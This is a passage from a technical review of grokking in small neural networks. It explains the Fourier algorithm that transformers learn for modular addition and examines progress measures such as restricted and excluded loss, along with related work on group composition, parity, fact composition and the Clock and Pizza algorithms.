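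m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a 50 per cent chance and six for 90 per cent. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on prime and composite moduli of very different sizes, and the number of frequencies learned closely followed a logarithmic curve. Solutions with a single frequency exist, but the networks rarely learned them. This explains why a network needs several frequencies but not why it stops at a few, since the largest possible lead requires every frequency.

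### Evidence that the network works this way

The first sign of the algorithm was periodicity in the trained network. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. A random embedding contains roughly equal amounts of every frequency. When Nanda and colleagues transformed the trained embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had a noticeable size. The later parts of the network used only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they called the key frequencies. The attention weights and neuron activities they plotted were also periodic. Of the 12,769 wave components of the logits, viewed as functions of a and b, only 20 were large, and these were the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five key frequencies.

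Any network that had learned the task would show some of this periodicity. If the logits depend only on how far c is from a + b, they can always be written as a sum of cosines of w(a+b−c). This network's use of so few frequencies is the informative finding, since a network that gave the right answer one fixed score and every wrong answer another would use all 56 equally.

More specific evidence for the trigonometric identities comes from the output weights. The table that connects 512 neurons to 113 logits could contain up to 113 independent patterns, but it has about ten (approximately rank 10), a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the table's overall size. Nanda and colleagues then measured what the neurons contribute to each pattern. For the cosine at frequency 14, the contribution was mainly 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb).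 The identity requires these two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and there would be no reason to expect such a close match if the network combined the waves in some other way. Across the ten patterns, the single wave that the algorithm predicts explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance in the neurons' contribution. A formula with only five adjustable numbers, one amplitude per key frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

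Individual neurons also fit the description, though less completely. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. The output weights of these neurons used the same frequency. For example, the 44 neurons that responded to frequency 14 influenced the logits almost only through the cosine and sine of that frequency. The network therefore runs largely separate calculations for each frequency and adds the results at the end.

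The remaining evidence comes from the ablations that Nanda and colleagues performed on the finished network.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) part of the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key-frequency part of the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
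| Keep only the ten output patterns | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten output patterns | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits made the loss considerably worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. This changes the probability of the right answer only in the seventh decimal place, but it shows that the network does not need what was removed. The loss of 5.27 without the ten patterns is more important, because it is worse than the 4.73 that results from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Nanda and colleagues derived two progress measures from the circuit, the restricted loss and the excluded loss, by applying the same kinds of ablation to earlier checkpoints.

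### What changes from run to run

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same settings and different seeds. All four used the same algorithm, but with different frequencies and with three or four of them instead of five.

| Seed | Key frequencies | Loss | Loss without key frequencies | Loss with only key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
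| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Counting the main run, three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) appear in two runs each. If every run drew its frequencies at random from the 56, chance would produce about 2.8 such repeats on average. So these runs give no evidence that training favours particular frequencies, and nothing in the task would make it do so. Multiplying every number by 3 modulo 113 turns each correct equation into another correct equation but changes the frequencies. The network receives the numbers only as arbitrary symbols, so this relabelling doesn't change the task it has to learn.

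An experiment that gave networks their frequencies in advance suggests the same conclusion. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) used a modified transformer that rescales its internal lists of numbers to a fixed length and learns addition modulo 113 very quickly. When its embedding started with a chosen set of sines and cosines, it took 720 epochs on average to pass 95 per cent test accuracy. With five other sets of five frequencies, picked at random, it averaged between 760 and 880 epochs, and with no frequencies supplied it took 1,240.

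Progress measures for a new run cannot reuse the key frequencies of an old one. Nanda and colleagues identified each network's key frequencies from its output weights after training.

The algorithm was much more stable. Nanda and colleagues also varied the share of questions used for training, the number of layers and the modulus, and reported that every network that had weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm. The cosine formula fitted some networks less well than others. One network, trained on 80 per cent of the questions, had only two key frequencies, and the formula explained only 64 per cent of the variance in its logits. Networks regularised by dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were also harder to describe. With a dropout rate of 0.2, they had eight or nine key frequencies, their embeddings were not concentrated on a few waves, and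 the formula explained between 71 and 74 per cent of the variance. Other researchers have since described rival algorithms for the same task, so the stability has limits.

The number of neurons involved in the calculation can also change while the algorithm stays the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks on addition modulo 31 with a range of learning rules, each combining a method for computing neurons' error signals with a method for turning those signals into weight changes. Every rule that led to grokking produced the Fourier algorithm. With standard backpropagation and Adam (an optimiser closely related to AdamW), the outgoing weights were spread about as widely as if 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer contributed equally. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the error signals to be the same size for every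 neuron, this figure rose to 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. A measure that counts active neurons would therefore give very different readings for two networks that run the same algorithm.

### Why particular frequencies dominate

If the task favours no frequency, which frequencies the network learns must depend on the starting weights or the sample of training questions. Recent theory explains how small initial differences can determine which frequency a single neuron learns.

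In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explained why waves appear by deriving them from the training data. For a given a, the answer is always a places further on than b. The tables that describe these shifts for different values of a all have the same building blocks, the Fourier waves. In a two-layer network with small starting weights, each frequency therefore grows almost independently of the others early in training.

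For one neuron and one frequency, let the wave have amplitude s in the weights from a, in the weights from b and in the weights to the output. If the three waves are aligned, their growth is approximately

ds/dt = Cs² − λs,

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, this is the equation for the relevant weights in the disjoint-PolyNet with k = 3, where growth is slow for a long time and then extremely fast. A small head start becomes a large lead. If one frequency starts at 1.1 and another at 1, the second has only reached about 10 when the first reaches 100. Weight decay adds a threshold, because a wave that starts below λ/C shrinks.

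In the analysis by He and colleagues, the growth of a wave also depends on the cosine of the mismatch between its phases in the input and output weights, and training gradually removes this mismatch. The frequency that comes to dominate a neuron typically started with a large amplitude and a small mismatch. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

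These results describe neurons one at a time and do not explain why the whole transformer kept only five of 56 frequencies. In the two-layer networks that He and colleagues trained on every pair modulo 23, different neurons settled on different frequencies and together covered all 11. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every frequency, and that adding an embedding or more layers sharply reduces the number. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has a trainable embedding that all its neurons share, which likely explains why it kept so few frequencies, but the theory does not yet cover that architecture.

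The best evidence on which frequencies persist in networks with an embedding is statistical. Ding and colleagues took ten random starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the training data. Three to five frequencies typically remained at the end. The stronger a frequency was in the starting embedding, the more often it persisted, with a correlation of 0.85. The relationship was also causal. When they strengthened one frequency well above the others before training, it persisted nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did.

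Predicting the outcome for a single frequency is harder. Ding and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each frequency's starting strength and its rate of change in the first few steps. It separated the frequencies that persisted from those that vanished with 83.8 per cent accuracy. But a modulus of 59 gives 29 frequencies, and if three to five persist, predicting that every frequency will vanish is right 83 to 90 per cent of the time. Unless they balanced the two groups before testing, the classifier did no better than that. The starting weights affect which frequencies are likely to persist, but these results do not show that a network's key frequencies can be identified at the start of training.

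## Modular addition: following the algorithm through training

Nanda and colleagues used the restricted and excluded losses to measure how much of the finished algorithm each checkpoint contained. The restricted loss is a checkpoint's loss when they keep only the key-frequency part of its output. The excluded loss is its loss on the training questions when they delete that part. As the circuit grows, the restricted loss should fall and the excluded loss should rise.

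### How to compute the two losses

1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 questions. For each possible answer c, this gives a table of 113 × 113 logits, one for every pair of a and b.
2. Apply a Fourier transform along both sides of each table, which splits it into a constant, waves in a alone, waves in b alone, and products of a wave in a with a wave in b.
3. For the restricted loss, keep the constant and the 20 products at the key frequencies, and set everything else to zero. For the excluded loss, set the key-frequency terms to zero and keep everything else.
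4. Add the remaining components back together into logits and compute the loss.

Excluded loss is measured on the training questions, where memorisation and the algorithm both favour the right answer. Deleting the algorithm's contribution therefore shows how well the network can do from memory. Memory doesn't help on unseen questions, so the same deletion there would reveal little about how much the network relies on memory versus the algorithm.

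Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, recomputed the curves from saved checkpoints of the run and found that the restricted loss (labelled "trig loss" in the notebook) was almost the same on the training questions as on all questions together. If the key-frequency part held memorised answers, its loss would be lower on the training questions.

The transform needs the network's output for every possible question, including the unseen ones, so the excluded loss depends partly on them even though only training questions are scored. Running the network on all 12,769 questions is easy, but a language model has too many possible inputs for this to be possible.

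The values also depend on which terms the ablation keeps. The algorithm needs only two combinations of the four products at each frequency, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). When Balcells kept only the constant and these combinations, ten across the five frequencies, the loss of the finished network fell from 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. The looser ablation by Nanda and colleagues gave 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Absolute levels from different implementations are therefore not comparable, and the evidence is how a curve changes from checkpoint to checkpoint.

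### Sparsity and total weight

Nanda and colleagues also tracked two quantities that require less knowledge of the circuit. The first is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all the values in a list are equal and close to 1 when one value makes up nearly all of the sum. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the sizes of the waves in the embedding and in the output weights. A network that used five of the 56 frequencies equally and ignored the others would have a coefficient of 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91. Computing the coefficient requires knowing to look for waves, but not knowing which frequencies the network uses.

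A network can learn the task and still have a low coefficient. In six finished networks trained with weight decay on 40 to 90 per cent of the questions, the coefficient for the embedding was between 0.62 and 0.80. Two networks trained with dropout instead had coefficients of only 0.25 and 0.26, yet their test loss was below 10⁻⁸.

The second quantity is the sum of all squared weights, which can be computed for any network. Weight decay lowers it, while the training loss raises it whenever larger weights make the network more certain of the right answers. According to Balcells, the sum was about 3.5 times larger just after memorisation, around epoch 1,000, than after the network had generalised. A fall in the sum is not specific to the circuit, though, because a network can also reduce its weights by memorising more efficiently. *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (Golechha,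 2024) reports grokking outside the range of weight sizes where earlier work suggested it would occur.

### An invented example

An example with two made-up numbers shows how these losses can diverge. Suppose memorisation gives one answer a logit lead of M over the others, and the algorithm gives the right answer a lead of F over the 112 wrong ones. On a training question, both leads go to the right answer, so its total lead is M + F. On an unseen question, suppose memorisation gives its lead to one wrong answer instead. The right answer's lead over that answer is then F − M.

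The losses are then:

- Training loss: ln(1 + 112e^(−M−F))
- Restricted loss: ln(1 + 112e^(−F))
- Excluded loss: ln(1 + 112e^(−M))
- Test loss: ln(1 + e^(M−F) + 111e^(−F))

| M | F | Training loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0007 | 4.73 | 0.0007 | 12.0 | 0% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.0001 | 1.12 | 0.005 | 6.0 | 0% |
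| 1 | 12 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 3.74 | 0.0007 | 100% |

In the first row, the network has only memorised, and its restricted loss is 4.73, the same as if it gave every answer equal probability. In the second row, the algorithm alone would answer every question correctly, and the restricted loss has dropped by three quarters. The network still gets every unseen question wrong because memorisation outweighs the algorithm by six logits.

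Accuracy changes only when F passes M. When M falls from 8 to 7 and F rises from 7 to 8, accuracy on unseen questions jumps from 0 to 100 per cent, while the restricted loss falls only from 0.10 to 0.04 and the excluded loss rises from 0.04 to 0.10. In a real network, the balance between F and M differs across the 8,939 unseen questions, so accuracy rises gradually during training.

### The three phases of the run

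Nanda and colleagues used the measures to divide the main run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Training loss | falls | flat | already low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
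| Total squared weight | peaks around epoch 1,000 | falls smoothly | falls sharply |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During memorisation, the excluded loss falls with the training loss, so the network is reducing its training error without the key frequencies. Memorisation continues after the network gets almost all the training questions right. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public rerun with the same modulus, share of questions used for training and number of epochs, training accuracy passed 99 per cent at epoch 136. The training loss still has far to fall at that point, because cross-entropy decreases as the network becomes more certain of answers that are already right.

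Circuit formation takes up 8,000 of the 14,000 epochs. The training loss stays flat while the excluded loss rises, so the network gives the same answers but depends increasingly on the key frequencies. This is the main evidence that the network makes steady progress during the plateau. If it were wandering at random among equally good ways of memorising, we would not expect its training performance to keep shifting onto the same five frequencies for thousands of epochs.

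Other curves support the same conclusion. When Nanda and colleagues fitted the cosine formula to the logits at each checkpoint, the amplitude of each cosine, which corresponds to F in the example, grew smoothly. Accuracy with only the key frequencies also improved before ordinary test accuracy did.

Balcells looked inside the network at the same checkpoints and found that two of the key frequencies already formed small peaks in the embedding at epoch 200. All of them were visible by epoch 7,000. The logits came to depend on the sine and cosine of w(a+b) earlier than the neurons did. The notebook credits Nanda with the possible explanation that the output weights can extract something useful even from neurons that respond at random, but neurons get little useful training signal while the output weights are random. The circuit would then form from the output backwards, but the order of the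 curves alone does not establish why.

### Why the jump comes during cleanup

Surprisingly, test loss dropped only after 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. In the example, test loss on an unseen question is roughly M − F while M is much larger than F, so a moderately strong circuit lowers the loss but the network still answers wrongly. Once F exceeds M, the loss shrinks exponentially as the gap widens.

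As the circuit grows, it also weakens the gradient that maintains the memorised answers. The training loss is ln(1 + 112e^(−M−F)), and when it is small, the gradient pushing M up is almost equal to the loss. This gradient becomes about seven times weaker between the first and second rows of the table. Weight decay still shrinks the weights that produce M at about the same proportional rate, so M falls.

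The gradient that pushes F up weakens by the same factor, so the algorithm must have some advantage over memorisation. Nanda and colleagues attribute this advantage to the finished circuit solving the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. In an appendix, they give a fuller explanation in which the network loses its memorised answers faster as the circuit nears completion, but they describe the evidence for it as only suggestive.

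In the example, the excluded loss rises mostly at the end, when M collapses. In the real run, it rose during circuit formation and levelled off once the test loss began to drop. So by epoch 9,400, the part of the output outside the key frequencies had apparently lost most of its ability to answer the training questions alone, but it was still spoiling the answers to unseen ones. The single number M cannot describe both effects. During cleanup, weight decay may therefore have removed something closer to leftover noise than to a functioning memory of the training set.

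The circuit was also still changing when test loss began to drop. At that point the restricted loss changed slope, and it kept falling. According to Balcells, the attention heads began to give equal weight to the two numbers only around epochs 9,000 to 10,000, and the neurons came to respond to single frequencies during the transition. Nanda and colleagues write that the sudden transition occurs after the network has learned the generalising mechanism. It would be safer to say that a usable version of the mechanism existed before the transition and that the network was still improving it.

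The removal of leftovers nevertheless accounts for much of the delay. The restricted loss dropped before the test loss, so for a time the network would have done far better on unseen questions if the rest of its output had been deleted. Balcells found that the test loss was 10,000 to 100,000 times the restricted loss during the transition, and that the ratio settled at around 230 afterwards.

### Other seeds, depths, data and moduli

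The four extra networks, trained from other seeds, went through the same three phases. In each, the restricted loss fell before the test loss (a figure caption has "train loss" instead of "test loss", which must be a slip, since training loss falls first). Memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the later phases began and ended at different times. Knowing that memorisation had finished would therefore not be enough to predict how long the plateau would last.

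Two-layer transformers gave similar but messier results. Their training included "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss, which Nanda and colleagues suspect happen when an optimiser with an adaptive step size handles gradients of very different sizes. They also caused slingshots in a one-layer network by computing the loss with less numerical precision. They plotted excluded loss for only one two-layer run, and there it still rose fairly smoothly before the network generalised.

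The amount of data determined whether there was a plateau at all. With modulus 113, they found:

| Share of questions used for training | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 10 or 20% | no generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 30 to 50% | grokking, later with less data |
| 60% or more | immediate generalisation |

The networks that generalised at once also learned the Fourier algorithm, so the circuit can form without a long plateau. Those runs had no hidden period for a progress measure to detect.

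Changing the modulus had a related effect because it changes the number of questions. Networks trained with modulus 109 behaved just like those trained with 113. With modulus 53, 30 per cent of the questions is only about 840 examples, and the networks never generalised until Nanda and colleagues raised weight decay from 1 to 5. They suggest that so few examples can be memorised with small weights, so weight decay does little to favour the algorithm. With modulus 401, the same share is about 48,000 examples, and the networks generalised immediately at all six weight-decay settings. They also generalised without a delay when the share was cut to 20 per cent, but with 5 or 10 per cent they memorised and never generalised. If any share produces grokking with modulus 401, it is probably between 10 and 20 per cent, a range Nanda and colleagues did not test.

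### Training without weight decay

A typical run without weight decay memorised the training questions and never generalised. Its excluded loss did not rise, and Nanda and colleagues concluded that the circuit had probably not begun to form. The run is a valuable control because it shows that excluded loss does not rise merely because training continues, but it used only one seed. Nanda and colleagues also do not explain which frequencies the plotted "full" excluded loss leaves out in a network that never acquired any key frequencies.

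Dropout, like weight decay, can produce grokking. It did so at rates of 0.2 and 0.5, with all three seeds tried at each rate. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1 regularisation) never did. "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" speculates that this penalty pushes the network to rely on few neurons, while the Fourier algorithm uses many.

The same appendix is inconsistent about how weight decay affects the delay. It says that less weight decay leads to slower grokking, but the average times it gives show the opposite: about 3,000 epochs for a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 for 1, and 20,000 for 3. The main text and the caption of the accompanying loss curves also say that less weight decay slows grokking, so the times for 0.3 and 3 were most likely swapped.

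### Could the measures have given a warning?

The excluded loss began to rise near epoch 1,400, about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped near epoch 9,400. But calculating it requires the key frequencies, which were identified from the finished network, and someone watching the run at epoch 3,000 would not have known them. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, and the network's choice differs from seed to seed.

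Nanda and colleagues give a partial answer in a footnote. One can compute an excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately, instead of removing the key frequencies, and take the largest. Removing a frequency that the network does not use should leave the loss nearly unchanged, so a large value means that the network depends on at least one frequency. This method needs no information from later in training. They left out the plots and reported only that the results were broadly similar.

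There is good reason to believe them. Balcells plotted the excluded loss for each key frequency separately, and these curves began to rise around epoch 1,400. The largest of all 56 values is at least as large as the largest of the five for the key frequencies, so it must climb with them once they exceed the background from the other frequencies. Removing a single frequency can also have a large relative effect. In the finished network, removing frequency 52 from the neurons' activity raised the loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.024, a factor of about 120,000, although a network with a loss of 0.024 still gets most answers right. Only the missing plots would show how early in memorisation the maximum rises clearly above the background.

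An observer could also try to read the key frequencies from a partly trained network. All of them were visible in the embedding by epoch 7,000, about 2,400 epochs before test loss dropped. It is uncertain whether an observer could have identified them that early, because the person who did so already knew where the peaks would be. The embedding's unused sixth frequency could have misled someone who didn't know.

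With the method in the footnote, researchers don't need to know which frequencies matter, but they still need to know that the network relies on frequencies, which they learned by analysing a fully trained network. They can reuse that knowledge for a second network on the same task, but for a new task they would have to find the mechanism before they could watch it form. The measure can work poorly even on a closely related task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks trained on modular subtraction also depend on frequencies outside the key set, which makes their restricted loss much worse than their ordinary loss. The Gini coefficient assumes less about the circuit, but it changed mostly during cleanup, when the test loss was falling anyway.

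There is also little evidence about false alarms. The run without weight decay is the only failed run for which Nanda and colleagues plotted the excluded loss. Their networks trained with weight decay but too little data would be a harder test, because they also memorised and then plateaued, and their total weight might well fall too. A rise in the maximum excluded loss in those runs would be either a false alarm or evidence of a circuit that started to form but never replaced memorisation.

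Even a reliable warning would not give the timing of the transition. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general notion of a critical point that would let them predict it. In the example, the critical point is F = M, but the restricted loss tracks only F. The excluded loss measures memory on the training questions, where it helps, rather than on the unseen questions, where it does the damage. Extrapolating from the restricted loss would not solve this. It fell slowly through circuit formation and then faster at the transition, so extending the slow part of the curve would probably have placed the drop in test loss too late.

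## Other small tasks: where the method repeats and where it misreads

Nanda and colleagues derived their two losses from one algorithm for one task. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tried the same approach on composition in finite groups, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it.

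### Composition in groups

Their main example was the group S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Combining two rearrangements means performing one after the other, and the order matters. One way to compute with such elements is to assign each a matrix so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works as follows:

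1. The embeddings turn the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which is the case when c = ab.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)). Each frequency therefore corresponds to one representation, and the Fourier algorithm is a special case of the representation-based algorithm.

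S5 has six basic representations, not counting the trivial one. The "sign" representation assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The "standard" one assigns a different 4 × 4 matrix to each of the 120 rearrangements. Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with no attention and 128 ReLU neurons for 250,000 epochs on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs. The finished network used only these two representations. Removing the standard one from the neurons' activity raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, and removing the sign raised it to 0.0009.

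To compute the restricted loss, they kept only the part of the neurons' activity that matches ρ(ab) in those two representations, 17 dimensions out of 128. To compute the excluded loss, they removed that part and evaluated the network on the training pairs. The three phases reappeared on a longer timescale, with memorisation lasting until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation until 87,000 and cleanup until 120,000. The excluded loss rose while the training and test losses were flat, and the restricted loss began to fall before the test loss did.

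The circuit formed less smoothly than in modular addition. Much of the hidden progress came in a jump at around epoch 50,000, when the standard representation appeared in the embeddings. This was still about 37,000 epochs before the test loss dropped.

The sign representation, which appeared at about epoch 250, shows how a measure can give a false alarm. A network that has learned only the sign can rule out half of the 120 answers, so it would be right at most once in 60 attempts. Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks with between 32 and 256 neurons, and found that even those that never generalised learned the sign early. A measure that responds to any representation would therefore have given a warning in runs where the ability never arrived. Tracking each representation separately avoids this, because we can prove in advance that the sign alone cannot solve the task.

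There are also only six candidate representations. Over 50 seeds, networks most often used two, typically the sign and the standard one, but some used more, and none used the six-dimensional one. In a run with another seed, the loss dropped, levelled off, and dropped again after the network learned a five-dimensional representation at around epoch 100,000. An observer who tracked only the sign and standard representations would have missed the cause of the second drop. However, they could have computed the losses for all six.

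Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four seeds each for a network without attention and a transformer. These are average final losses for five of the groups, where C113 and C118 are addition modulo 113 and 118, D59 is the group of rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon, and S6 rearranges six objects:

| Group | No attention: test loss | No attention: restricted loss | Transformer: test loss | Transformer: restricted loss |
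|---|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0069 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.021 |
| C118 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0036 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.26 |
| D59 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| S5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| S6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

They summarise the table by saying that keeping only the ρ(ab) part does not affect performance. That is true of the permutation groups, where the restricted loss is lower than the test loss. In modular addition, the restricted loss is between 400 and 1.5 million times higher than the test loss. These networks seem to rely on something that the ablation removes, although the restricted loss is still far below the 4.7 or so that guessing would give, and one poor seed in four can dominate an average. This version of the measure therefore fits worst on modular addition, the task for which researchers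 first devised the measure.

### A parity network that becomes sparse

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found much less internal change before behaviour changed in a parity task. They trained a network of 1,000 ReLU neurons to compute the parity of 3 bits out of 40 from a fixed sample of 1,000 strings, with five seeds. They measured what they call effective sparsity by removing the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and counting the fewest that could remain without changing any prediction.

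This number fell by orders of magnitude, to 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two. Eight neurons are enough to give each of the eight three-bit patterns its own detector, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six. They speculate that the networks implement variants of these solutions. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the five runs produced it.

Effective sparsity can be computed from the training data alone, but it fell at the same time as the test loss, so it could not be used to predict the drop. The norm of the surviving neurons (the overall size of their incoming weights) was about the same as that of the other neurons until slightly before the transition, then grew rapidly while the others' norm decayed. Computing this measure requires knowing which six or eight of the 1,000 neurons will survive, and Merrill and colleagues identified them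 from the finished network.

The network could have been learning earlier even though the norm was flat. A neuron with 40 weights of size 1 has a norm of about 6.3. If the weights on the three relevant bits double and the other 37 shrink by 13 per cent, the norm stays the same, but the neuron becomes much more sensitive to the relevant bits. The work of Barak and colleagues suggests that a measure based on individual weights could detect this change.

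Merrill and colleagues also found a case where above-chance accuracy was not a sign of the circuit. When they trained transformers on modular addition, accuracy on unseen equations rose above chance well before grokking and stayed at the level a network could reach by answering a + b with its memorised answer to b + a. On division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, accuracy stayed near zero. The part of a network that researchers call memorising can therefore generalise in a limited way.

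### A circuit for combining two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied a larger network, an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer, on a task closer to language. They generated 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each and trained the network on single facts and on combinations of two. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964", the network should complete "Barack's wife is born in" with 1964.

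With 7.2 combined facts in training for each single fact, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen combinations stayed at or below 9.2 per cent until then, and approached 100 per cent only after about 50 times as many steps. With 18 combined facts per single fact, accuracy on unseen combinations reached 96.7 per cent before the network had finished fitting the training data, so there was no plateau.

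Wang and colleagues explain this by how much each solution has to store. With 38,000 single facts and nine combinations for each, memorising everything takes 380,000 entries. A circuit that looks up one fact and then the other needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 76,000 entries. Adding combinations raises the first number but not the second, so the circuit needs relatively less storage, and weight decay favours the solution that stores less.

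To follow the circuit through training, they used causal tracing. They ran the network on a question, replaced one internal state with the corresponding state from a slightly different question, and checked whether the answer changed. A state's causal strength is the share of questions on which replacing it changed the answer. In the finished network, the lower layers look up the first fact and store its answer (Michelle, in the example) at layer 5. The upper layers use that answer to look up the second fact. When the network had just fitted its training data, the state at layer 5 had very little effect on the output, but its causal strength then increased smoothly.

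Like the excluded loss, causal strength is measured on training questions and can change while the model's answers stay the same. But Wang and colleagues do not claim that it rises before accuracy on unseen questions, which was already improving over hundreds of thousands of steps. Their results therefore show that a circuit forms after memorisation, but not that measuring its strength would reveal this learning before accuracy does.

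They also found that the intermediate answer was already readable at layer 5 at the start of grokking, when the network hardly used it. A measure of whether the information is present would have shown half of the circuit in place throughout. Causal strength avoids this mistake because it measures whether the output depends on the information.

Wang and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of the single facts, which the network saw in training only on their own. Even with a complete circuit, and after 2 million steps, it could not combine them. It had the intermediate answer and the second relation in the right places at layer 5, but its upper layers had no copy of the second fact, because nothing in training had required one. A circuit's strength on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to how the network will do on others. In a second task, comparing attributes such as the ages of two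 people, the network looked up both facts in the lower layers at the same time, and it did generalise to the facts it had seen only on their own.

### A second algorithm for modular addition

All of these measures assume that researchers have identified the right mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second mechanism for modular addition. They call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock, because it adds angles around a circle. The second algorithm, the Pizza, takes the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

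On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 if 12 counts as 0. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network can identify this line using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, and it does not need attention to multiply anything.

The final scores of the two algorithms at one frequency are:

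- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The additional factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely added modulo 59, and its main frequencies were 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 29, the factor is 0.08 at frequency 3, 0.44 at 17 and 0.39 at 44, so the other two partly offset the weakness at frequency 3. With only one frequency left in the embedding, the network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent.

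Zhong and colleagues used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. The first compares how sensitive a score is to the embedding of a and to the embedding of b. The Pizza algorithm treats the two symmetrically. The sensitivities were 99 per cent similar in a network with constant attention and 33 per cent similar in a standard transformer. The second test, distance irrelevance, measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low for the Pizza algorithm, because the difference determines most of the score. It was 0.17 in the constant-attention network and 0.85 in the standard transformer.

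Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers in which a setting between 0 and 1 determined how much the attention weights could vary with the input. Low settings gave mostly Pizzas and high ones mostly Clocks, with a sharp boundary that moved to higher settings in wider networks. Many networks fitted neither description. The researchers classed the embeddings as circular in only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and in 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Their criterion rejects any embedding whose main directions each mix several frequencies, so some of the other networks may still have used waves.

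### What a Clock measure would show on a Pizza network

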